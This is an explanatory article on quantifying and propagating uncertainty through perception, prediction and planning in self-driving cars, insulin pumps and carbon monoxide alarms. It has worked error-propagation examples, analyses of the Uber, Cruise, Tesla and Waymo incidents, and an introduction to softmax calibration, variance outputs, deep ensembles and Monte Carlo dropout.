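# Uncertainty Quantification for Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles, Health Monitors and Home Automation

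## What uncertainty is and how it travels from sensor to action

Uncertainty quantification means reporting how wrong an estimate may be along with the estimate itself. A laboratory does this when it gives a mass as 20.00 grams, plus or minus 0.02. The need is more pressing for self-driving cars, wearable health monitors and home alarms because they act on their estimates, often before any person has seen them. If a car estimates that a pedestrian is 30 metres away, the true distance may be 28 or 33 metres, and braking that suits the longer distance may come too late for the shorter one.

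Engineers usually describe such a machine as a chain. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five links for a car: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The sensors are cameras, lidars (which time the return of laser pulses) and radars (which get distance and speed from radio echoes). Perception turns their data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian at 30 metres". Prediction estimates what the pedestrian will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. Some authors add a link for working out the car's position, but the order hardly varies.

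*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a car infers most of what its planner needs rather than measuring it directly, including the outlines of objects, the free road, a pedestrian's intent and the risk of collision. With a single camera, software has to estimate even distance from cues such as apparent size, and it can assign high confidence to an estimate that is badly wrong.

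An insulin pump with a glucose sensor has the same links. The sensor produces a signal, software converts it into a glucose level, more software forecasts future levels, and a rule determines whether to keep delivering insulin. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a 2025 position statement from Italian diabetes associations, describes one such system, Basal-IQ. It suspends insulin if the current reading (perception) is 70 mg/dL or lower, or if it forecasts a level of 80 mg/dL or lower within the next 30 minutes (prediction).

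A carbon monoxide alarm has a short chain from sensor to action. The gas does harm by displacing oxygen in the blood to form carboxyhaemoglobin, but the alarm measures only the air. According to *Carbon monoxide alarm codes*, from UL, the American body whose standard these alarms must meet, the sensitivity test is based on a carboxyhaemoglobin level of 10%, which may cause a slight headache or no noticeable symptoms. The standard therefore sets a time window for the alarm to sound at each gas concentration. *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Conformance Testing to UL 2034* (Brookman, 2014) gives the windows from the 2008 edition as 60 to 240 minutes at 70 parts per million, 10 to 50 minutes at 150, and 4 to 15 minutes at 400. When staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission tested twelve units of one battery model at 70 parts per million, eleven sounded after 84 to 103 minutes and the twelfth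 after 159, so all twelve passed. The standard handles uncertainty by allowing a wide window and does not require alarms to report a confidence level.

### Why parts that pass singly can fail together

Engineers can build and test each link in a chain like this separately, which makes the parts easier to check and faults easier to find. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is necessary but not enough. Every part can stay within its permitted error rate while the errors add up to a disaster, because each part treats the previous part's output as fact.

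In their example, a car approaches a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception part detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If perception passes on hard decisions, the prediction part receives a description of a car that is not signalling and not in the turning lane, and forecasts that it will carry straight on. The planner then drives into the junction, even though prediction and planning have both worked correctly on what they received.

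If perception passes on probabilities instead, its best guess may be just as wrong, but the planner can still account for the other possibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perception gives a probability of 0.3 that the indicator is flashing. A system that keeps only the likelier answer passes on "not flashing", and if 2% of cars without a flashing indicator turn anyway, the planner prepares for a 0.02 probability of a turn. If the predictor receives the 0.3 itself, and 90% of cars with a flashing indicator turn, the probability of a turn is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.28. The planner then has reason to slow down, even though the image is the same.

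McAllister and colleagues argue that each part of the system should both output a probability distribution (a list of possible answers with a probability for each, or a curve over a continuous quantity) and accept one as input. Accepting distributions is harder. In 2017, robotics already had plenty of methods with probabilistic outputs but far fewer that took probabilistic inputs, and an uncertainty estimate has no effect if the next part cannot use it. Only the last step, the command to the steering and brakes, has to be a single definite choice. To get distributions from neural networks, they proposed Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods that treats the network's parameters as uncertain.

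The planner must still decide when to act. A planner that stopped for every small probability of collision would never leave the kerb, and according to the same paper, a car built only to minimise collisions would not move. Passing probabilities forward moves the decision to the stage where the consequences of both errors can be compared. This is an improvement, but the junction example was hypothetical, and experiments with working predictors came only later.

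### The terms for stating uncertainty

Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. McAllister and colleagues give the examples of an over-exposed photograph and a featureless wall, where the information is missing from the image. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable training data could reduce it. A pedestrian detector trained only on daylight scenes has high epistemic uncertainty on its first night drive. The distinction matters to a builder because the remedies differ. Training on night-time images would help the detector, but it would not recover the information missing from an over-exposed photograph.

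The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and on what the system measures. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, the standard case of pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the same uncertainty counts as aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that aleatoric uncertainty can shrink if the system measures something extra. More training data won't let a camera see through fog, but adding a radar can reduce the uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two-way view contains contradictions and needs replacing. System builders can still use the division to ask whether more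 training data would help and whether another sensor would, as long as they don't treat the answers as fixed properties of the world.

Neither question covers every sensor error. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* distinguishes random errors, which scatter around the true value, from systematic errors, which shift readings in the same direction every time, and from sudden errors caused by conditions such as fog or ice. Averaging many readings reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

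*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a detector marks a thousand objects as "pedestrian, 80%", about 800 of them should turn out to be pedestrians. If only 600 do, the detector is overconfident. Calibration alone does not make a detector useful. One that gave every object the same probability, equal to the overall share of pedestrians, would be perfectly calibrated and of no help to a planner. (Sensor engineers also use the word for lining up one instrument with another, which is a separate matter.)

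*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated range. If a glucose monitor gives readings such as "110 mg/dL, 90% range 95 to 125", about nine in ten true values should fall inside their ranges over many readings. Coverage has to be judged together with the width of the range, because a range of 20 to 600 would cover nearly every true value but be useless to the wearer.

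A *covariance matrix* describes how widely several errors spread and how they vary together. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each quantity (the squares of the standard deviations), and its off-diagonal entries are the covariances between pairs. Suppose software estimates a pedestrian's speed from the difference between successive position measurements. If the latest position is half a metre too far forward, the estimated speed will be too high as well. The two errors therefore have a positive covariance, and any later calculation that combines position and speed has to account for it.

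### One propagation by hand

The rule for carrying errors through a calculation is much older than self-driving cars. NIST, the US standards institute, sets it out in its Technical Note 1297 as the law of propagation of uncertainty. For a result y that depends on two inputs, it reads:

u²(y) = a² u²(x₁) + b² u²(x₂) + 2ab u(x₁, x₂)

Here u(y), u(x₁) and u(x₂) are standard deviations, u(x₁, x₂) is the covariance of the two inputs, and a and b are the changes in y per unit change in x₁ and x₂, respectively.

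Take a pedestrian whose position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m and whose speed has one of 0.3 m/s. If she keeps her speed, her position after 3 seconds is her present position plus three times her speed, so a is 1 and b is 3. Three seconds is a realistic horizon. McAllister and colleagues reckoned that a lidar range of about 100 m and a speed of about 30 m/s leave roughly 3.3 seconds to look ahead. If the two errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the sum is short:

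u² = 0.5² + 3² × 0.3² = 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06

The standard deviation is the square root, about 1.03 m, so it has doubled in three seconds. The table gives the same sum for other horizons, and a version where the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and so a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
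| 0 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 1 | 0.58 m | 0.70 m |
| 2 | 0.78 m | 0.95 m |
| 3 | 1.03 m | 1.23 m |
| 5 | 1.58 m | 1.80 m |

Suppose the planner keeps the car 1 metre clear of where it expects her to be in three seconds. If it uses the current error of 0.5 m for that prediction, and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that she ends up more than a metre nearer the car's path appears to be 2%. With the properly propagated error of 1.03 m, the chance is about 17%, and with correlated errors it is about 21%. The 2% figure is too low because the calculation left out a term, not because a sensor failed or a network misread an image.

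The sum also shows that money is better spent on reducing the speed error, which contributes 0.81 of the 1.06. Halving the position error only brings the result down to 0.93 m, while halving the speed error brings it down to 0.67 m. Radar measures speed directly, but only along its line of sight, and a pedestrian crossing the road moves mostly at right angles to that. Glucose forecasts have the same structure. If a pump extended a straight line through recent readings, an error of 0.5 mg/dL per minute in the slope would become 15 mg/dL after half an hour, which is more than the gap between Basal-IQ's two thresholds.

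All of this depends on the 0.5 and the 0.3 being correct. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes what happens when they are not. If a camera is misaligned with the lidar by one degree, the sideways error is 1.75 m at 100 m and about half a metre at 30 m, which is as large as the pedestrian's stated standard deviation. Perception then matches the person in the camera image to the wrong lidar points. The tracker, which follows objects from one moment to the next, receives measurements that seem to agree and gives her position a small covariance. The forecast is therefore too narrow, and the planner accepts a gap in which the real probability of collision is above its limit. Every component passes its distribution on, in line with the 2017 argument, but the distribution was wrong from the start, so the false confidence carries through to the planner.

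### What was open in 2017, and what still is

The hand calculation had one pedestrian, two numbers and a straight line, but a street has dozens of detected objects, each with an uncertain class, position and speed, and some of them may not exist. McAllister and colleagues knew of no work on scene prediction from uncertain inputs. They sketched one approach, a map of the road in which each cell holds the probability that something occupies it. Each object would contribute in proportion to the probability that it exists, and its contribution would be blurred by the uncertainty in its position. They left this as an open problem, partly because doing it in real time looked extremely difficult.

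An alternative is to pass samples. Perception draws, say, fifty versions of the scene that fit its data, and prediction and planning run on each. This works for distributions of any shape, but each sample adds computation. If a 100-millisecond control loop processes fifty samples one after another, it has 2 milliseconds for all the work on each. The paper also left open how to represent epistemic uncertainty with less computation, and how to tell whether a system that does badly needs a better model or a better estimate of the model's uncertainty.

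When a car predicts how people will move and only then plans its own path, the predictions leave out how people react to the car. A pedestrian may, for example, stop because the car slows down or step out because it stops. Without these interactions, forecasts over 3 to 10 seconds can spread until they cover the whole road. For the pedestrian above, the standard deviation of her predicted position is about 3 m after 10 seconds, which gives a 95% range about 12 m wide.

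Progress since then has been uneven. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that several recent predictors use uncertainty about an object's class or state, but most still do not. *SUPER-AD* (2025) finds a similar gap in planners that learn the whole task at once, where even those that use uncertainty overlook the part that arises in perception. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) partly addresses the amount of computation that sampling requires. Its method draws plausible scenes under a fixed budget and estimates how much the plan would improve if the uncertainty were resolved. If the plan would be the same whether a distant shape is a bin or a bollard, there is little reason to spend computing time on telling them apart.

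The chain from sensor to action has become harder to see. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end network, which learns to go from sensor data to driving as a single task. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast with Waymo, the robotaxi company, is greatly exaggerated. Waymo has also moved from many small modules to a few large models, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the old arrangement unmaintainable at scale. But the chain still has distinct links. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses the sensor data, another predicts other road users and generates the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it. The components exchange both explicit objects and embeddings, which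 are long lists of numbers that the network has learned to use but that have no fixed meaning for a human reader.

Embeddings probably address some of the 2017 complaint, since they can preserve ambiguity that a hard label would discard. But nobody can check an embedding against observed frequencies as they can "pedestrian, 80%". McAllister and colleagues anticipated this problem. They favoured training the whole chain together, because a perception component trained alone may learn to outline clouds as carefully as the car in front, but they also wanted each major stage to produce an output that people can read.

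## Learning from road failures what a vehicle must be able to doubt

Crash records show what happens when one part of a driving system passes a wrong estimate to the next. Investigators can reconstruct such a failure second by second if the software logged outputs that people can read, such as an object's label and predicted path. Uber and Cruise had such logs for the first two cases below. The evidence for the other two, involving Tesla and Waymo, comes from a regulator's open investigation and a company's own account. Four cases cannot show how often such failures happen. Each failure may also have had a more important cause than badly estimated uncertainty, such as a distracted operator, a crude rule, a missing sensor or a shortage of remote staff.

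### Uber in Tempe: keeping alternatives open

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software interpreted its detections of her from then on.

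| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
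| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and the usual goal of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software discarded the tracking history whenever the label changed, which explains the pattern in the table. After nearly every new label, it treated her as stationary, and if the label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It never predicted that she would walk across the road, although she was doing so the whole time. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about 5 metres sideways between 5.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact. That is more than the width of a lane, and the sensors could have measured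 it even if the software could not classify her.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. During that second the software was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was meant to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. Afterwards the software would brake at up to 7 m/s² only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

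A rough calculation suggests that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking when the label first changed to "bicycle". It was then about 50 metres away, and stopping from 45 mph (20 m/s) within Uber's limits on braking and on how quickly braking may build up takes about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. The hardest stop that Tempe police thought possible on that road, at 0.92 g, takes about 21 metres even with no delay in the brakes.

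The Tempe crash shows that perception software should keep its record of an object's motion when the label changes, and should keep several possible labels while the evidence is mixed. Frequent label changes are a sign of high uncertainty, but Uber's software passed on only the latest label. If it had kept "pedestrian" as even a 30% possibility, along with the woman's sideways motion, that would have justified slowing down gently while there was still room.

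The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and looked down again from 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture for weak risk assessment and oversight of its operators.

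Uber's design also lacked the hypothesis that a pedestrian might jaywalk, and the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal. It could extend their observed motion across the road, but only if the "pedestrian" label persisted, and in Tempe that label never appeared. A well-calibrated probability would have been of limited use to such a predictor. Volvo's own emergency braking, a much simpler system, might have done better, but Uber's software switched it off whenever it was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made changes that did not require estimating probabilities: it preserved an object's tracking history when its label changed, allowed maximum braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and left Volvo's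 system available.

The one-second delay is the strongest case for better uncertainty estimates, because it applied to every emergency regardless of how strong the evidence was. With a confidence estimate that engineers could trust, the car could have braked lightly on weak evidence and hard on strong evidence.

### Cruise in San Francisco: doubting one's own state

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco correctly labelled a pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her, and it tracked her as she crossed its lane. A human driver in the next lane then struck her with a Nissan and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran her over. The robotaxi stopped, then almost immediately began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, and a law firm's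 review of Cruise's dealings with regulators.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on factors including who was involved, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the impact seemed, according to a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. To find the point of impact, the software used the object's tracked position just before contact. By then, Exponent found, the woman was mostly hidden from the lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The track therefore put her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Instead, the software chose a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, a fallback that brings an automated vehicle to a safe state, in this case by stopping in the outermost lane.

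The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to carry out the manoeuvre. But the map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting her, moved off again at 1.83 seconds and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A wheel began to slip at 3.8 seconds because her body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds the accumulated mismatch between the wheels triggered a fault response, which brought the car to a final stop at 8.8 seconds, when the software had still not recognised that a person was underneath.

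Exponent ruled out the unsteady class label as a factor in the car's later movement, because the collision software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a pedestrian. The car's errors concerned its own situation: where the impact had occurred, what was beneath it and whether it was already in a suitable place to stop. A vehicle must be able to account for uncertainty in its own state, especially after a collision, when its last good measurement may be out of date.

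Keeping "frontal impact" as a possibility could have changed the decision even if "side impact" remained the best guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gives a 90% chance to a side impact and a 10% chance that someone is under the car. Staying still would certainly block a lane, while pulling over would have a 10% chance of dragging someone. Pulling over is the better choice only if blocking a lane is at least a tenth as bad as dragging a person, which nobody would accept.

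A fixed rule would have led to the same decision without any probabilities. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that a car that may have just hit a pedestrian should wait for a person to look. He notes that the Cruise car waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving again, and that remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. He suggests that Cruise designed the car this way partly because robotaxis had been heavily criticized for stopping and blocking traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and, according to NHTSA, stated that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was.

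Before the impact, the software again lacked a hypothesis, in this case that two other road users might hit each other. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its forecasts for her and for the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. But the planner only checked each forecast against the robotaxi's own path, so a more accurate spread around either forecast would not have helped. Koopman also criticises the robotaxi's speed, which more than doubled while she was crossing its lane because the software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. She did clear the lane, but the higher speed left less time to react when the Nissan threw her back.

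Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in the lane, would have prevented the collision. The actual command came 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan struck her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible. Exponent's account of the system's mistaken side-impact finding is more credible than its view on avoidability, because it reflects badly on Cruise and fits the car's logged movements.

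### Tesla in fog and glare: detecting impaired sensing

In Tempe and San Francisco, investigators found no sensor faults. The Tesla investigation concerns cameras that may be working properly but cannot see through fog, dust or glare from a low sun. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and warn the driver. Such software is a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks another component during operation and signals when people or other software should not trust that component's output.

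NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it closed that evaluation and opened a deeper engineering analysis, EA26002, covering nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary, describes crashes in which the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

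Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It estimated that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. There may have been more than nine crashes, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all of them uniformly. In the document that opened the new investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated monitor and listed six more recent incidents to examine.

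A vehicle cannot rely on its detector's confidence scores to recognize impaired sensing, because an object the detector misses gets no score. If glare completely hides the car ahead, the detector outputs no object, and the planner receives what looks like an empty road. The vehicle therefore needs a monitor that uses something other than the list of detected objects. One such monitor would estimate how far away the cameras could detect a stationary car in the present conditions and compare that with the vehicle's stopping distance.

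Time matters as much as accuracy. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with answers due by 12 August, the agency asked Tesla for four intervals for each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver:

- from the moment an obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
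- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

According to Exponent's review of research for the Cruise case, drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a driver who takes 2.5 seconds travels 75 metres before braking, and then another 64 metres if the car slows at 7 m/s². The alert therefore has to come at least 139 metres, or 4.6 seconds, before a stationary obstacle. The monitor must recognise the fog and issue the alert before that point, so even an accurate monitor may be too late if it takes several seconds to detect the fog.

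A more sensitive monitor would give earlier warnings but also more false ones, and drivers may learn to ignore them. NHTSA asked about the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, the monitor's counts of correct and false detections, and any changes made to reduce false braking. It also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed its investigation of the opposite error, unexpected braking, on the day of the letter, citing the low hazard to drivers.

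The missing radar is the obvious alternative explanation, since radio waves pass through fog and dust that block a camera's view. NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on vision alone. It also asked for evidence on the "direct photon-counting" method that Tesla has publicly said eliminates the effect of glare. If the method works, it reduces the need for a monitor in glare, though not necessarily in fog.

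But the choice of sensors also affects how well a car can tell that something is wrong. When a radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, the disagreement is a warning. A car with only cameras has to detect the impairment from the impaired images themselves. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated, reports that Elon Musk considers such conflicts more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Conflicts are dangerous for a system that must pick one reading and discard the other, but less so for one that can register the disagreement as uncertainty and slow down.

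The other rival explanation is driver supervision. From the circumstances of the nine crashes, NHTSA suspected that drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. The agency quoted Tesla's publicity to the company, including a post on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It has not yet said which of these factors caused the crashes. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. No recall or closure of EA26002 had come to light by early December 2026, when 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as under way.

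### Waymo in a power cut: doubts that arise together

Stopping to wait for human guidance would have spared the woman in San Francisco the second part of her ordeal, but two years later, cars that did this helped to jam the city's streets. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across major routes. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described Waymo's robotaxis standing in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

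Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software was already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though it occasionally asks a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the power cut produced what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed some answers enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over and park.

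This can happen even when no single car is unduly cautious. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 makes a request once every two hours, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. That comes to 500 requests an hour, and ten workers can answer 1,200. If a power cut makes each car ask once every 25 minutes, which would still seem rare to a passenger, the total rises to 2,400 an hour, twice what the workers can handle. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait half an hour for its answer.

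The ten workers would be enough if the cars' doubts were independent, because only a few cars would usually need help at once. A power cut gives them all the same doubt at the same time, as would an earthquake, a sudden fog or a faulty software update. In the terms of the earlier pedestrian calculation, their doubts have a positive covariance, and leaving it out makes the extreme case look far too unlikely. Designers must therefore expect doubts to arise together when they set how readily a car asks for help and how it behaves if no answer comes. Stopped cars can also make the shortage of workers worse. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is hard if each car is treated as a separate case.

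Waymo's uncertainty estimates may have been fine, and the company may have had too few people or too cautious a rule. Waymo's explanation points more to the rule. It had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, they had worked in smaller power cuts, and it was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises another possibility, since the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks and a car without a connection cannot receive an answer however many people are on duty. Waymo did not mention the networks or give figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so outsiders cannot distinguish a shortage of people from a loss of signal.

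To reduce uncertainty across its fleet, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A single dark signal might be a local fault, or the camera might have missed a light that is on. Information that the whole district has lost power makes the second explanation much less likely, so the car has less reason to request confirmation. The same information can resolve this uncertainty for hundreds of cars, but it does not help when a car is uncertain for another reason, such as a police officer directing traffic.

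## Estimating the uncertainty of a perception network

If Uber's software had kept "pedestrian" as a 30% possibility, something would have had to supply the 30%. The obvious source is the set of class scores that almost every image classifier already produces. The last layer of the network computes a raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

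pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax outputs look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the network is right. For example, if the raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling all three raw scores raises the pedestrian output to 0.95. Training tends to enlarge the raw scores because this can lower the loss even when the network already classifies its training images correctly. An output of 0.95 may therefore reflect long training as much as a clear image.

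Softmax also divides all of the probability among the listed classes. A mattress on the motorway belongs to none of the three, but one of them may still get nearly all of the probability. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods for driving, notes that networks make confident mistakes on inputs that differ enough from their training data. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, has the same weakness. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that the entropy of softmax scores reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

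Class scores are still hard to beat for sorting familiar images by risk. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared eighteen methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One task was to pick out the network's own wrong answers, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier. The reasons to use a more elaborate method are therefore that some quantities, such as distance, have no class score, and that some scenes are unlike the training data.

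### Predicting a variance along with each value

A network that estimates distance normally outputs one number. Engineers can give it a second output, the variance σ² of its error, and train both outputs with the Gaussian loss:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / 2σ²(xᵢ) + ½ log σ²(xᵢ) ]

Here f(xᵢ) is the predicted distance for image i and yᵢ is the true distance. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true distance under a normal distribution, with a constant left out, so it is low when the model gave the true distance a high probability. If the prediction is 2 m off, the loss is 7.3 for a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 m, 1.2 for 2 m and 2.3 for 10 m. The loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation matches the actual error, so the images don't need uncertainty labels. It also gives less weight to noisy examples, which can make the distance predictions more accurate. *The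 Road to Safety* cites gains of 1 to 3% on three image datasets.

The predicted variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, such as the extra error for a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, but it gives little warning of unfamiliar scenes. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found that epistemic estimates increased on images unlike the training set, while aleatoric estimates did not. Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, likewise found aleatoric estimates unreliable on such data.

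Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that the predicted variance also includes the network's own systematic errors. Suppose the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 m and the network always places cyclists 2 m too far away. The variance that minimises the loss is 1² + 2² = 5 m², a standard deviation of about 2.2 m. This total matches the size of the actual errors, but all of it is labelled as noise, even though better training could remove most of it.

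### Comparing several networks

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, engineers can train several networks that all fit the data and see where they disagree. A *deep ensemble* consists of M networks trained on the same images from different random starting points. If each member m outputs a distance fₘ and a variance σₘ², and f̄ is the average distance, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

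total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ − f̄)²

Each member of an ensemble, for example one of three networks, predicts the distance to an object such as an adult pedestrian, along with a variance for that distance. The average of the members' variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted distances estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

| Member | Distance | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared gap from the average |
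|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 m | 1 m | 1 | 4 |
| B | 30 m | 1 m | 1 | 0 |
| C | 32 m | 2 m | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 30 m | | 2.00 | 2.67 |

The combined estimate is 30 m, with a total variance of 4.67 and therefore a standard deviation of 2.2 m. More than half of the variance comes from disagreement between the members, which suggests that more training images of this kind would help. The epistemic figure is very rough, though, because there are only three members.

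For classes, the same split uses entropy. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty, the average of the members' entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. If all three members give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If they give it 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but 0.48 bits are now epistemic, which the averaged probability alone would not show.

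*Monte Carlo dropout* gets several answers from one network. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal signals to zero during training, so that the result cannot depend on any one of them. Engineers usually switch it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on and run each image through the network T times. For classes, the prediction is the average of the T outputs:

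p(y | x) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, θₜ)

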